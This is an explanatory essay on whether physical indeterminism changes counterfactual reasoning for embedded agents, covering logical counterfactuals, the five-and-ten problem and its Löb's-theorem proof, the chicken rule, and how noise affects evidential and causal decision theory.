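# Does physical indeterminism change counterfactual reasoning for embedded agents?

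## What is the problem, and why would determinism matter to it?

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would happen if something false were true. Making a choice involves some of it. A driver deciding between two roads compares how the trip would go on each but will take only one, so one of the trips never happens. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, mostly takes such comparisons for granted. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. If it also knows enough about itself to work out what it will do, these comparisons become hard to make sense of.

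Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork with a complete copy of its own program in memory. Given everything the robot has observed, the program outputs "left". This is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 8 = 56. To predict what would happen if it went right, the robot has to suppose that its program returns an output it does not return. This supposition, called a logical counterfactual, contradicts arithmetic as well as the physical facts. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if I go right, I arrive early" and "if I go right, I fall in the river" are both true, and the robot cannot use them to choose a road. In the best-known example, the five-and-ten problem, an agent takes $5 instead of $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing.

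In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask which actions a decision procedure "could have taken" when it is going to select exactly one. They say the difficulty is easiest to illustrate in a deterministic setting, so it is natural to suspect that determinism causes it.

However, a deterministic environment produces the puzzle only if the agent is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the field, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he can ask what it would do with any sequence of presses. The game may be perfectly deterministic without raising the puzzle for him, because nothing in it determines which buttons he will press. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is just another fact about that environment,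 so she has no function to feed different actions into.

Much of the theory of ideal agents has concerned agents like Alexei. The standard model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that believes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace environments with "universes" that include the agent, so it has to predict its own actions along with everything else it will observe. They allow the laws of these universes to be stochastic. Demski and Garrabrant do not mention determinism in their four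 marks of an embedded agent, which are that it lacks clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

### Determinism and chance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if its complete state at one time and the laws of nature together entail everything that happens later. Physical indeterminism means that the same past and laws allow more than one future.

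The encyclopedia entry treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected, though people often confuse them, partly because of Pierre-Simon Laplace's picture of an intelligence that calculates the whole future from the present positions and forces. No agent inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future, whether or not the world is deterministic, and chaos can make even a small system unpredictable over a short time. Parts of an indeterministic world, meanwhile, can be very predictable. The entry describes a world that is deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, a particle pops into existence somewhere in a region with a radius of a thousand light-years. Determinism is false in that world, but this would not change anyone's worries about free action. Indeterminism can help an agent choose only if it occurs somewhere relevant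 to the choice, so the robot's problem would not change either.

Chance is objective probability, the probability an event has given the laws and the past, regardless of what anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives two principles about chance that matter for decisions. Under the first, an agent who knows that an event has a chance of 0.3, and has no better information, should believe to degree 0.3 that it will happen. Under the second, if an event has some chance of happening, then it does happen in at least one possible world with the same history up to now. The second principle is close to a method for constructing counterfactuals, in which the agent keeps the history fixed and varies what comes next. It is the best reason to think that counterfactual reasoning would be easier for an agent like the robot in a chancy world.

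Philosophers dispute whether chance requires indeterminism. Intuitively, an event that the past has determined has no chance of failing to occur. Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, notes that philosophers increasingly reject this and allow chances strictly between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. They may be right about coins and horse races, but such chances do not make a second future compatible with the same complete past and the same laws, so they do not make a second road possible for the robot in that sense.

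Quantum mechanics does not settle whether our world is deterministic. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, describes how a system's wavefunction changes deterministically over time. Collapse theories add a random jump, which happens at measurement on the Copenhagen interpretation and spontaneously in GRW theory. The many-worlds interpretation has no such jump and is deterministic. David Bohm's 1952 theory is also deterministic. In it, particles always have definite positions, and a second equation guides their motion. If the starting positions are suitably distributed, Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Extending it to modern particle physics remains a problem, and John Bell's extension is indeterministic. The agreement in predictions is awkward for anyone who thinks that sound counterfactual reasoning needs real chances. A robot in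 a Bohmian world and a robot in a collapse world could run the same program and have the same experiences, even though only the robot in the collapse world would have alternatives.

### Three ways for a choice to be open

A choice is *physically* open if the past and the laws allow both actions. It is *epistemically* open if the agent does not know which action it will take. It is *computationally* open if the answer is already fixed, as a program's output is for given inputs, but the agent has not yet worked it out. People easily confuse these because they tend to occur together in ordinary life. But a choice can be open in one sense and not another, as it can be for the robot if its engineers give it different rules for the fork.

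Say the rule is to go left unless one particular atom decays in the next second, and the chance of that is one in a trillion. If a collapse theory is true, the past and the laws allow both roads. Yet by any everyday standard the robot knows that it will go left, and it has nothing left to calculate. (Strictly, it should keep a trillionth of a doubt, since belief ought to follow chance. Short of a crystal ball, physical openness always brings at least that much ignorance with it.)

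Now suppose physics is deterministic and the robot's rule is to follow a card that somebody sealed in an envelope yesterday. The card reads "left", so only one road is physically possible. The robot can't work out which one by reasoning about its program, because the program just refers to the card. It doesn't know what the card says, but it can find out by opening the envelope.

In the last case, physics is still deterministic, and the robot's rule is to go left if the millionth decimal of pi is odd. Before the robot starts the calculation, an engineer it has every reason to trust looks up the digit and tells it that it will go left. The robot then knows what it will do, and physics permits nothing else, but it has yet to do the calculation itself. Without the engineer's tip, it would also not know what it will do, even though it would need only arithmetic, and no further observation, to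 find out. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. A deliberating agent is usually in this position, because its choice is the output of a computation it has not finished. Quantum indeterminism bears directly on the case with the atom, but does not affect those with the card or pi.

### Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Theories of rational choice differ over which counterfactuals an agent should use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them:

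`V(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) × U(o)`

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *U(o)* is how much the agent values an outcome, and *P(o | a)* is the agent's probability for that outcome given that it performs act *a*.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about and holds everything else fixed. *Decision-making under determinism*, an essay on exactly this combination, gives a version due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

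`EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_o Ch_K(o | a) × U(o)`

Each *K* is a hypothesis about the chances, and *Ch_K(o | a)* is the chance of outcome *o* given act *a* if *K* is correct. The weight *P(K)* is the same for every act. Performing an act may be evidence for one hypothesis over another, but a causal decision theorist ignores that evidence when evaluating the act.

Both formulas fail for some acts that the agent will not perform, but for different reasons. *P(o | a)* is usually defined as the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. EDT uses the agent's own probabilities, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is certain it will not do *a* ends up dividing zero by zero. Skyrms's formula uses chances instead, and under determinism the chance of every act the agent does not perform is zero, whether or not the agent knows it. Chances conditional on those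 acts are therefore undefined if they are defined as ratios, and the essay suggests taking conditional chances as basic instead.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An LDT agent chooses as if it were selecting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes that procedure, including outside its own head. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, credit the idea to Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reached it independently. LDT counterfactuals vary the algorithm's logical output rather than the hardware's motion. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, represents a decision algorithm as a mathematical function that takes a situation and an option and returns an expected value. The function's values could not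 have been different, so LDT needs the same kind of counterfactual that the robot at the fork could not handle.

The standard case for telling the theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes it as follows. A predictor examines a participant and then prepares two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the participant to take both. The participant chooses between these options only after the boxes are prepared.

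| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *R* be the probability that the prediction is correct, assumed to be the same whether a participant takes one box or both. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × *R* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − *R*) + 1,000. The two are equal at *R* = 0.5005, and above that EDT recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both at any accuracy, since the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and taking both earns $1,000 more in either column of the table. An LDT agent takes one box if it believes that a sufficiently accurate prediction comes from running its own decision procedure, because then the prediction changes along with the choice.

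A threshold of 0.5005 is barely better than a coin toss. Neal, who thinks that taking both boxes is right in such cases, describes predictors that could exceed it today by using statistical patterns in what is known about people. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree even when a participant's choice is far from perfectly predictable. Neal also stipulates that participants are free to reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes, though he adds that "free" here need not imply indeterminism.

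### Two opposed claims

Some would dispute that last remark. Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie, writing in 1977, called the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem "idle" if the participant's previous character determines the choice, and was less dismissive if it does not do so rigidly. There is a serious argument for this attitude. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws of nature, so it ought to hold both fixed when comparing its options. Under deterministic laws it cannot, as *Decision-making under determinism* explains, because the past and the laws together entail what it will do. *Special-science counterfactuals* finds the same difficulty in counterfactuals generally, because the "if" part could not have been true given what came before. If the laws were chancy in the right place, the robot could go right without any change to its past or the laws. Deliberation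 seems to presuppose something like this, since people who deliberate assume that they are able to perform more than one action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) observes. According to this argument, the alternatives are real in an indeterministic world and the puzzle goes away.

The opposing claim is that the puzzle does not depend on physics. The robot's problem arises from its program, which returns "left" on those inputs whether its transistors obey Bohm's equations or a collapse theory. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* describes the universe in its raw form as containing only the choice the agent makes, with alternatives appearing when somebody constructs counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein, who introduced the puzzle with a deterministic agent, write that a stochastic environment "does not much help". If they are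 right, an agent in an indeterministic world still has to work out what would happen if it chose differently, and the chance that it might have done so does not provide the answer.

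## Where does the five-and-ten argument use determinism?

The five-and-ten problem is a good place to test these two claims, because it comes with a proof, and anyone can go through the proof looking for the line that needs determinism. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent and the universe around it are two short programs, A and U:

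```
A():
    for a long but limited time, look for proofs of sentences like
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if one turns up in which x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

A standard programming trick called quining lets the two programs refer to each other's source code. U returns whatever A returns. The arrow is the material conditional, the "if ... then" of elementary logic, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

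A takes the five if it can show that the five leads to more money, and otherwise it takes the ten. A short search fails to show this, but given enough time, A always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

### The proof

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns what a formal system, such as the Peano axioms for arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. With □P for "P is provable", it reads:

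`□(□P → P) → □P`

If the system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P", then it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove such statements only for sentences that it can prove anyway, not for every sentence P.

Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then A, if it searches long enough, finds that proof or another one in which x > y.
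2. Either way, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. So "if A returns 10, U returns 0" has a false first half, and for that reason alone it is true.
5. Both halves of P are therefore true. All this follows from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can go through the same steps and prove that if P is provable, then P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
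7. A finds a proof and returns 5.

(Since A's search has a time limit, a strict version needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which exists.)

A has not made a logical mistake. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true because A does not take the ten, just as "if 7 × 8 = 57, I get 0" is true because 7 × 8 is not 57. "If I take the ten, I get 10" is also true, and A can prove it by reading U, but A's rule responds only to a proof that favours the five. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. A takes the five because it can prove that the ten is worth little, and it can prove this because it takes the five. Thinking for longer does not help, because A has no false belief to correct. Experience does not help either, because A never takes the ten and so never sees what it pays.

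### What the proof assumes

The argument rests on these assumptions:

- A's program is fixed, and A knows it. Without the text, A would have nothing from which to prove anything about itself.
- A acts on what it proves. This is how the argument gets from "P is provable" to "A returns 5".
- The material conditional stands in for the counterfactual. Step 4 would fail for any kind of "if" that a false first half does not automatically make true.
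- The search is long enough to reach the proof, and the formal system can establish that it is.

Together they require that logic settles what A returns. If "determinism" means this, the proof depends on it throughout. But this is a fact about a program that would hold even if nobody ran the program on a physical machine, and none of the seven steps involves a law of nature.

Adding chance to the payoffs makes this easier to see. Suppose a collapse theory is true and a quantum coin decides what each bill is worth, so that the five pays $4 or $6 and the ten pays $8 or $12, with equal chances. Physical determinism is now false, and false in a place that matters to the agent. An agent that wants as much money as possible on average needs U to return the expected payoff, which is 5 for the five and 10 for the ten. So U is the same program as before, and A still takes the five. (Chance inside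 the agent is another matter, because its hand might then do something other than what A returns.)

Soares and Fallenstein expect a similar difficulty with their proof-searching procedure. It looks for proofs of definite outcomes, which may not exist in a stochastic environment. A version that maximized expected utility would instead evaluate each option conditional on the program choosing it. That condition has probability zero for every option the program does not choose, so evaluating those options would require dividing by zero, as in evidential decision theory.

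Slepnev (2011) mentions determinism in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one of the posts that started this line of research. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a member of the LDT family.) He writes that when an agent in a deterministic universe chooses one action, it is true that choosing another would have made Santa appear. Read as a material conditional, this is just as true in an indeterministic universe, because it requires only that the agent does not take the other action, whether or not it could have. But a proof-searching agent acts only on what it can prove, and Slepnev adds that such conditionals become provable if the universe is computable.

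Physical determinism is not enough to create the problem either. The robot that follows a card in a sealed envelope may live in a deterministic world, but it cannot prove from its program alone which road it will take.

How the agent searches also matters. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making the five the response to a proof and the ten the default. They therefore consider an agent that looks for any proof of what the two bills lead to and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, since the non-spurious proof is very short. However, spurious proofs can be short too, and they need not get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows how a spurious proof could end up the shorter one by accident. If the branch of U that pays 10 includes a long, complicated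 computation, a non-spurious proof has to work through it, but a spurious proof can skip it and may therefore be shorter.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out exactly how the agent's choice depends on its search. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and checks whether "if I take this action, I get this much" is provable. It checks with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a proof exists. The agent stores the first payoff that passes for each action, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. If the agent provably won't take some action, every payoff on that action's list passes, so it stores the first one.

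With the two bills, suppose the list for the ten starts with 0 and the list for the five starts with 5. If there were a proof that the agent does not take the ten, it would store 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would not take the ten. A proof that the agent does not take the ten would therefore make this true, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so the agent takes the five. If the list for the ten starts with 10 instead, the agent stores 10 for the ten whatever it can prove about itself, and takes the ten. The physics, the payoffs and the agent's preferences are the same in both cases. In the LessWrong wiki's entry *5-and-10* (2026), an algorithm's vulnerability likewise depends on what the algorithm is allowed to deduce about itself.

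### Who found it

The question of how a machine can choose at all predates this proof. Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real*, argued in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, that even a deterministic universe has room for choices. The proof-searching agents came out of discussions on the LessWrong forum and a decision theory mailing list around 2011.

It is harder to say who first noticed the problem with spurious proofs. In his 2012 post, Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein, later Soares's co-author, with pointing it out first, but gives no date. He wrote the post because two other forum members, Vladimir Nesov and orthonormal, had asked for a formal version. In it, an agent acts on any valid proof it receives about which action is best, and Slepnev uses Löb's theorem to build a proof-finder that supplies only valid proofs but still gets the agent to accept 5 instead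 of 10. He had already described the mechanism in his 2011 post, where an agent that acts on a "silly" counterfactual can make that counterfactual true by making its first half false. In 2013, Fallenstein wrote a technical note with "The 5-and-10 Problem" in its title, which Demski and Garrabrant cite for the problem.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov had already found a remedy, which he dates to April 2011 in a comment under Slepnev's post from that year. Before doing anything else, the agent checks, for each action, whether there is a proof that it will not take that action. If there is one, it takes the action immediately. When there are only two bills, an agent that can prove it will take one takes the other. The remedy became known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

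Slepnev shows why the rule works for an agent with a halting oracle and a formal system S. Suppose S proved "if A returns 10, U returns 0". S also proves "if A returns 10, U returns 10" from the text of U. U cannot return both, so S would prove that A does not return 10. But the rule would then make A return 10, so S would have proved something false. This cannot happen if S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The spurious conditional is therefore not provable, and A can find only the right payoffs. In Slepnev's own example, Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs A's program, the agent takes one box and gets the million.

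The rule makes the agent unpredictable to itself in the sense that S can prove neither that A will not take the five nor that A will not take the ten. A's action is still fixed, and an outsider can work it out by assuming that S is sound, as the last paragraph did. S cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent cannot complete this argument in S. The choice stays computationally open for the agent however long it reasons in S. This requires no randomness. Slepnev notes that the universe is still perfectly deterministic, and that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

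Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is not clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also adapts poorly to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to immediately take any action with probability zero, but in the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. The need for an oracle is another problem for anyone who wants to build such an agent. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure also needs an oracle, but they think this is forgivable in a definition of good choice that is not meant to be run.

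Benson-Tilsen nevertheless proves that an agent of the kind described above can be sure of the best available payoff, whatever the actions' payoffs are, only if each of its lists starts with the highest possible payoff or with a symbol for infinity that outranks every payoff. Starting with infinity has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if the agent proved that it would not take the ten, it would value the ten above everything else and take it. Benson-Tilsen regards this result as "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may have to cripple their self-knowledge. That assessment seems about right, because the proof covers only a narrow class of agents.

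Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has the same protection because it goes through the outcomes from best to worst. This protects only the procedure's conclusions about itself. They also apply it to a program that always returns "Low", where "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. It is easy to prove that this program never returns "Med", so "if it returns Med, it earns 3" is also provable, and the procedure may pick "Med" as the program's best option. The chicken rule would not help here, since the program does not follow it. An agent with the rule can choose well for itself but still have no general way to tell what would happen if some program returned a different output.

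### "Implies" and "would"

A natural response is that nobody should have used the material conditional. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the five-and-ten problem on using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals so that proof-based methods could be reused. Philosophers have long distinguished the two. Dorothy Edgington (2008) compares "if she catches the four o'clock train she will be here by five" with the claim that she would have been here by five if she had caught it. Some philosophers treat the first sentence as a material conditional, but even they need a different account of the second. Otherwise, once she has missed the train, it would be equally true that if she had caught it she would have been here by five and that if she had caught it she would have been on the moon.

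This diagnosis is correct but incomplete. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true only because the "if" in step 4 is a material conditional, and A can't learn from it what the ten is worth. But researchers had a reason for using that conditional. Soares and Fallenstein explain that when the agent searches for proofs about "A returns 10", its designer doesn't need to locate it in its environment. If the universe contains a copy of A, or a predictor that runs A, the consequences for the copy also follow by logic.

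Benson-Tilsen mentions an alternative that would work for the two bills, which is to replace A with a program that simply returns 10 and prove what U then returns. This gives the correct answer because U is written to depend only on the action. But it gives up the agent's ability to recognize copies of itself by deduction, which is what made implication attractive. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about why the right answer seems so obvious from outside the problem. Anyone who can consider substituting different agents has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, which is most of what solving the problem requires. Nothing in the agent's environment marks that division for it.

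Replacing "implies" with "would" leaves open what "would" means. On many accounts, we evaluate a counterfactual by considering a possible world in which its "if" clause is true and working out what else is true there. But if A()'s code makes it return 5, there is no possible world in which A(), run correctly, returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that this rules out most existing accounts. Indeterministic physics could add worlds in which the agent's hand takes the other bill, but not worlds in which the program, run correctly, returns something else.

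Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the idea that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents invent them. They think the puzzle would remain, because intelligent agents do make decisions somehow, and people have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. These ideas do no harm, because the $5 still looks like the worse choice. A formal agent, however, can knowingly take the $5 because it has equally absurd ideas about what would follow from taking the $10. It is hard to imagine a person stuck like that, and Demski and Garrabrant say that we do not yet understand what people do differently.

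## Does random noise in the agent remove the problem?

An agent can still be certain which bill it will take when a quantum coin decides what the bills are worth. Noise in the agent itself looks more promising because it removes this certainty. It most clearly helps evidential decision theory (EDT), which divides by the probability of the act. Without noise, an EDT agent that knows it will take the five gets 0/0 when it tries to evaluate the ten.

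Now suppose that a hardware error makes the agent take the bill it didn't choose once in 1,000 choices. The probability that it takes the ten is 0.001, and the probability that it takes the ten and gets $10 is also 0.001. Dividing the second by the first gives a conditional probability of 1, so the agent correctly values the ten at $10. An error rate of one in a trillion would give the same answer.

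This repair only requires the agent to be uncertain about what it will choose, so it doesn't depend on indeterministic physics. Transistors would also fail in a deterministic Bohmian world, and an agent that doesn't know when they will fail can't be certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant report that people often propose the repair on the grounds that an AI can't know its hardware perfectly, even if it knows its source code perfectly.

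Very small probabilities do cause a practical difficulty. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that conditioning on an act the agent almost certainly won't perform may give nonsensical answers, because such estimates are less accurate. Suppose the agent above wrongly assigns a probability of 0.0005 to taking the ten and getting $10, and 0.0005 to taking the ten and getting nothing. Its beliefs are off by only one part in 2,000, but it now expects $5 from taking the ten, no more than from taking the five. A more serious problem remains even if the agent's probabilities are exactly right.

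### Two habits that confirm themselves

In this illustration, which uses made-up numbers, a cosmic ray strikes the agent's circuits once in 1,000 choices and makes it take the bill it was not going to take. Nothing else makes it depart from its habit. The agent uses EDT and knows all of this.

If the ray does no other harm, an agent in the habit of taking the five sees that the ten is worth 10 and changes its habit. But suppose the ray also does damage that lowers the agent's payoff by 100. This agent takes the ten only when a ray has struck, so it values the ten at 10 − 100 = −90 and keeps taking the five. An agent in the habit of taking the ten takes the five only when a ray has struck, so it values the five at 5 − 100 = −95 and keeps taking the ten.

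| | Value of the five | Value of the ten | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of taking the five, harmless ray | 5 | 10 | Switches to the ten |
| Habit of taking the five, damaging ray | 5 | −90 | Keeps taking the five |
| Habit of taking the ten, damaging ray | −95 | 10 | Keeps taking the ten |

Each agent's habit produces the evidence that supports it, and neither agent has a false belief. When the ray does damage, the first agent averages $4.905 per choice and the second averages $9.895. The ray strikes both agents equally often and does the same damage, so the first agent loses almost $5 per choice and gets nothing in return.

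More frequent rays would not help, since the first agent would still take the ten only when a ray had struck. Experience would not help either. Unlike the proof-searching agent, this agent occasionally sees the result of taking the ten, but that result is terrible every time. A second source of errors that did no damage would help. If these harmless errors were more than 19 times as common as the damaging ones, the average result of taking the ten would be better than 5, and the agent would start taking it.

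Demski and Garrabrant give a similar case. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that a cosmic ray could make it go right, but that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. They say that if this reasoning is why the agent always goes left, the agent has gone wrong. Uncertainty about hardware makes the counterfactual well defined but not reasonable, because a hardware failure is usually the wrong thing to imagine when considering another action.

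In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes this action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so EDT may rank a worse action higher. They conclude that undefined probabilities are not the main problem. Conditioning on an action brings in whatever could cause the agent to take it, even if that cause is unrelated to the action's consequences.

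Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids the mistake in the illustration. It gives the ray the same probability, 0.001, whichever bill the agent is considering, so the ten is worth 9.9 and the five 4.9. But the agent must know that the ray causes it to take the other bill, and not the reverse, and noise doesn't supply that knowledge.

Soares and Fallenstein cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that EDT can mostly avoid being misled by correlations if the agent knows enough about itself. In this example, the ten has a defined value only because a ray might have struck, and that value is wrong because the agent associates the ten with damage. Suppose the agent in the habit of taking the five could check its circuits before choosing, and found that no ray had struck. It would no longer associate the ten with damage, but it would also know that it was about to take the five, so the value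 of the ten would be 0/0 again.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case where they say Eells's defence does not apply. An AI that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the AI a message asking for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains all this.

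If the AI receives the message and pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it receives the message and refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does not affect whether the scandal happened. On average, an AI that would pay loses $100.2 million and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. It would make no difference if the scandal had depended on a quantum event, or if the AI had a small chance of pressing the wrong button.

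### Uncertainty and the spurious proof

Uncertainty also does not reliably stop the Löb argument that leads the proof-searching agent to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent may be 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem and still have the same problem within that 95%.

Suppose the agent evaluates both bills correctly in the other 5% of cases. In the 95%, it has a spurious proof that the ten yields 0. It then values the ten at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the five at 5. It takes the five, which makes the spurious conditional true in the cases the proof covers. With these payoffs, the agent would take the ten only if it were less than 50% certain that it was in the ordinary problem.

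### A program that chooses a probability

The noise so far has come from outside the program. A better design might give the program truly random bits and let it choose *p*, the probability of taking the ten. A quantum device then picks the bill, so both bills are physically possible and the agent can't know which one it will get.

To keep things simple, let the program choose between *p* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99. The universe program returns the expected payoff, which is 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 5*p*:

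```
A():
    for a long but limited time, look for proofs of sentences like
        (A() = 0.01 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 0.99 → U() = y)
        where x and y are 0, 5.05 or 9.95
    if one turns up in which x > y, return 0.01
    otherwise return 0.99

U():
    return 5 + 5 × A()
```

The Löb argument works as before. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 0.01, U returns 5.05, and if A returns 0.99, U returns 0". If P has a proof, A finds it or another proof in which x > y, and returns 0.01. U then returns 5.05, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because A does not return 0.99. So if P is provable, P is true, and the formal system can prove this implication. P is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and A returns 0.01.

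The agent therefore takes the five 99 times in 100. Which bill it takes on a given occasion is undetermined in every sense, but *p* is a fixed output of its program, and the argument now applies to *p*. Choosing *p* at random would only move the problem to the rule for choosing it.

A sensible objection to this example is that the agent sometimes takes the ten and gets $10 each time, so it should be able to notice that the ten pays $10. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the forum version of part of *Embedded Agency*, Gurkenglas turns this idea into a proposal. The agent always takes each bill with at least an infinitesimal probability ε. It assumes that its expected payoff is a linear function of these probabilities and looks for a proof of which linear function it is.

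Suppose the agent proved that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0. It would then take the ten with probability ε and expect 5 − 5ε, but it would get 5 + 5ε. Acting on the false claim would not make it true, so the Löb argument would fail. In the program above, the false claim concerns only a value of *p* that A does not return. In Gurkenglas's design, linearity connects that value to the one the agent does return, so the claim can turn out false.

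Garrabrant first reads this as exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action to learn what it leads to. On this reading, the agent would actually take the ten with some small probability, and merely being uncertain about whether it will would be worse, because the uncertainty would be unjustified. Gurkenglas replies that the events with probability ε never actually happen and serve only to keep the agent from dividing by zero. The random bit could be a constant that the agent treats as having an ε chance of flipping, so the proposal doesn't need physical chance. Garrabrant accepts that the agent doesn't need to actually explore.

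His main objection is that the agent assumes linearity without having observed it. He describes a game of matching pennies, in which the agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows the agent's probability of choosing heads but not the outcome. It picks heads if this probability is below one half and tails otherwise. An agent that chooses heads with probability 0.3 wins 30% of the time, and with probability 0.4 it wins 40% of the time. An agent that extrapolated from these results would expect to win every time by always choosing heads, but it would always lose. Gurkenglas responds by treating each probability as a separate action, which leads to the right answer of one half. Garrabrant replies that the agent still needs a way to tell which kind of situation it is in.

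He also asks what it would mean to prove that the payoff is a particular function of *p*. Suppose the agent proves that its *p* is one half and that its expected payoff is 7.5. This fits 5 + 5*p*, but it also fits a constant payoff of 7.5. Since *p* has only one actual value, the facts do not determine the function until someone separates the agent from its environment and asks what payoffs other values would have produced. The agent needed the same separation to evaluate the two bills.

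The Löb argument returns in Garrabrant's last example, where two agents with the same source code each choose between the two bills and both get nothing if they choose differently. An agent can prove that its twin does the same as it does, which makes the expected payoff 5 + 5*p*. By a Löb argument, it can also prove that its twin takes the five, which makes the expected payoff 5 − 5*p*. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting payoff functions falls back on taking the five, and this assumption completes the Löb argument.

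Gurkenglas replies that neither agent can prove the twins will match, because the random bits might come out differently for each of them. This does not seem to block the Löb argument. The bits may make it unclear which bill each twin ends up with, but the twins aim for the same one because they share a program, and the argument can be about what they aim for.

Garrabrant thinks that a true source of randomness would let the agent carry out CDT. If the agent has private random bits, and the designer guarantees that they affect the rest of the world only through its action, the agent can compare the cases where the bits make it take the five with those where they make it take the ten. This is almost like someone changing the action from outside. But the guarantee matters as much as the randomness, and the damaging cosmic ray does not meet it.

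### Are the alternatives "real" if physics is chancy?

Some people think that an indeterministic world makes most of this work unnecessary. The disagreement comes up in the comments on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, a forum post which argues that logical counterfactuals are about what an agent knows and not about the physical state of the universe. In the post's example, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player will choose A. The second player hears either that the first will choose A or that both will make the same choice. The first player is in the same physical state in both cases, but the second player treats the first player's choice as fixed after hearing the first statement and as varying with their own after hearing the second.

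One commenter objects that the post assumes determinism, which is an empirical question that decision theory can't settle. If more than one thing can actually happen, the commenter says, the world has "real counterfactuals" and an open future, so counterfactuals are not only logical. On this view, the alternatives are physically possible, and there is little left to explain.

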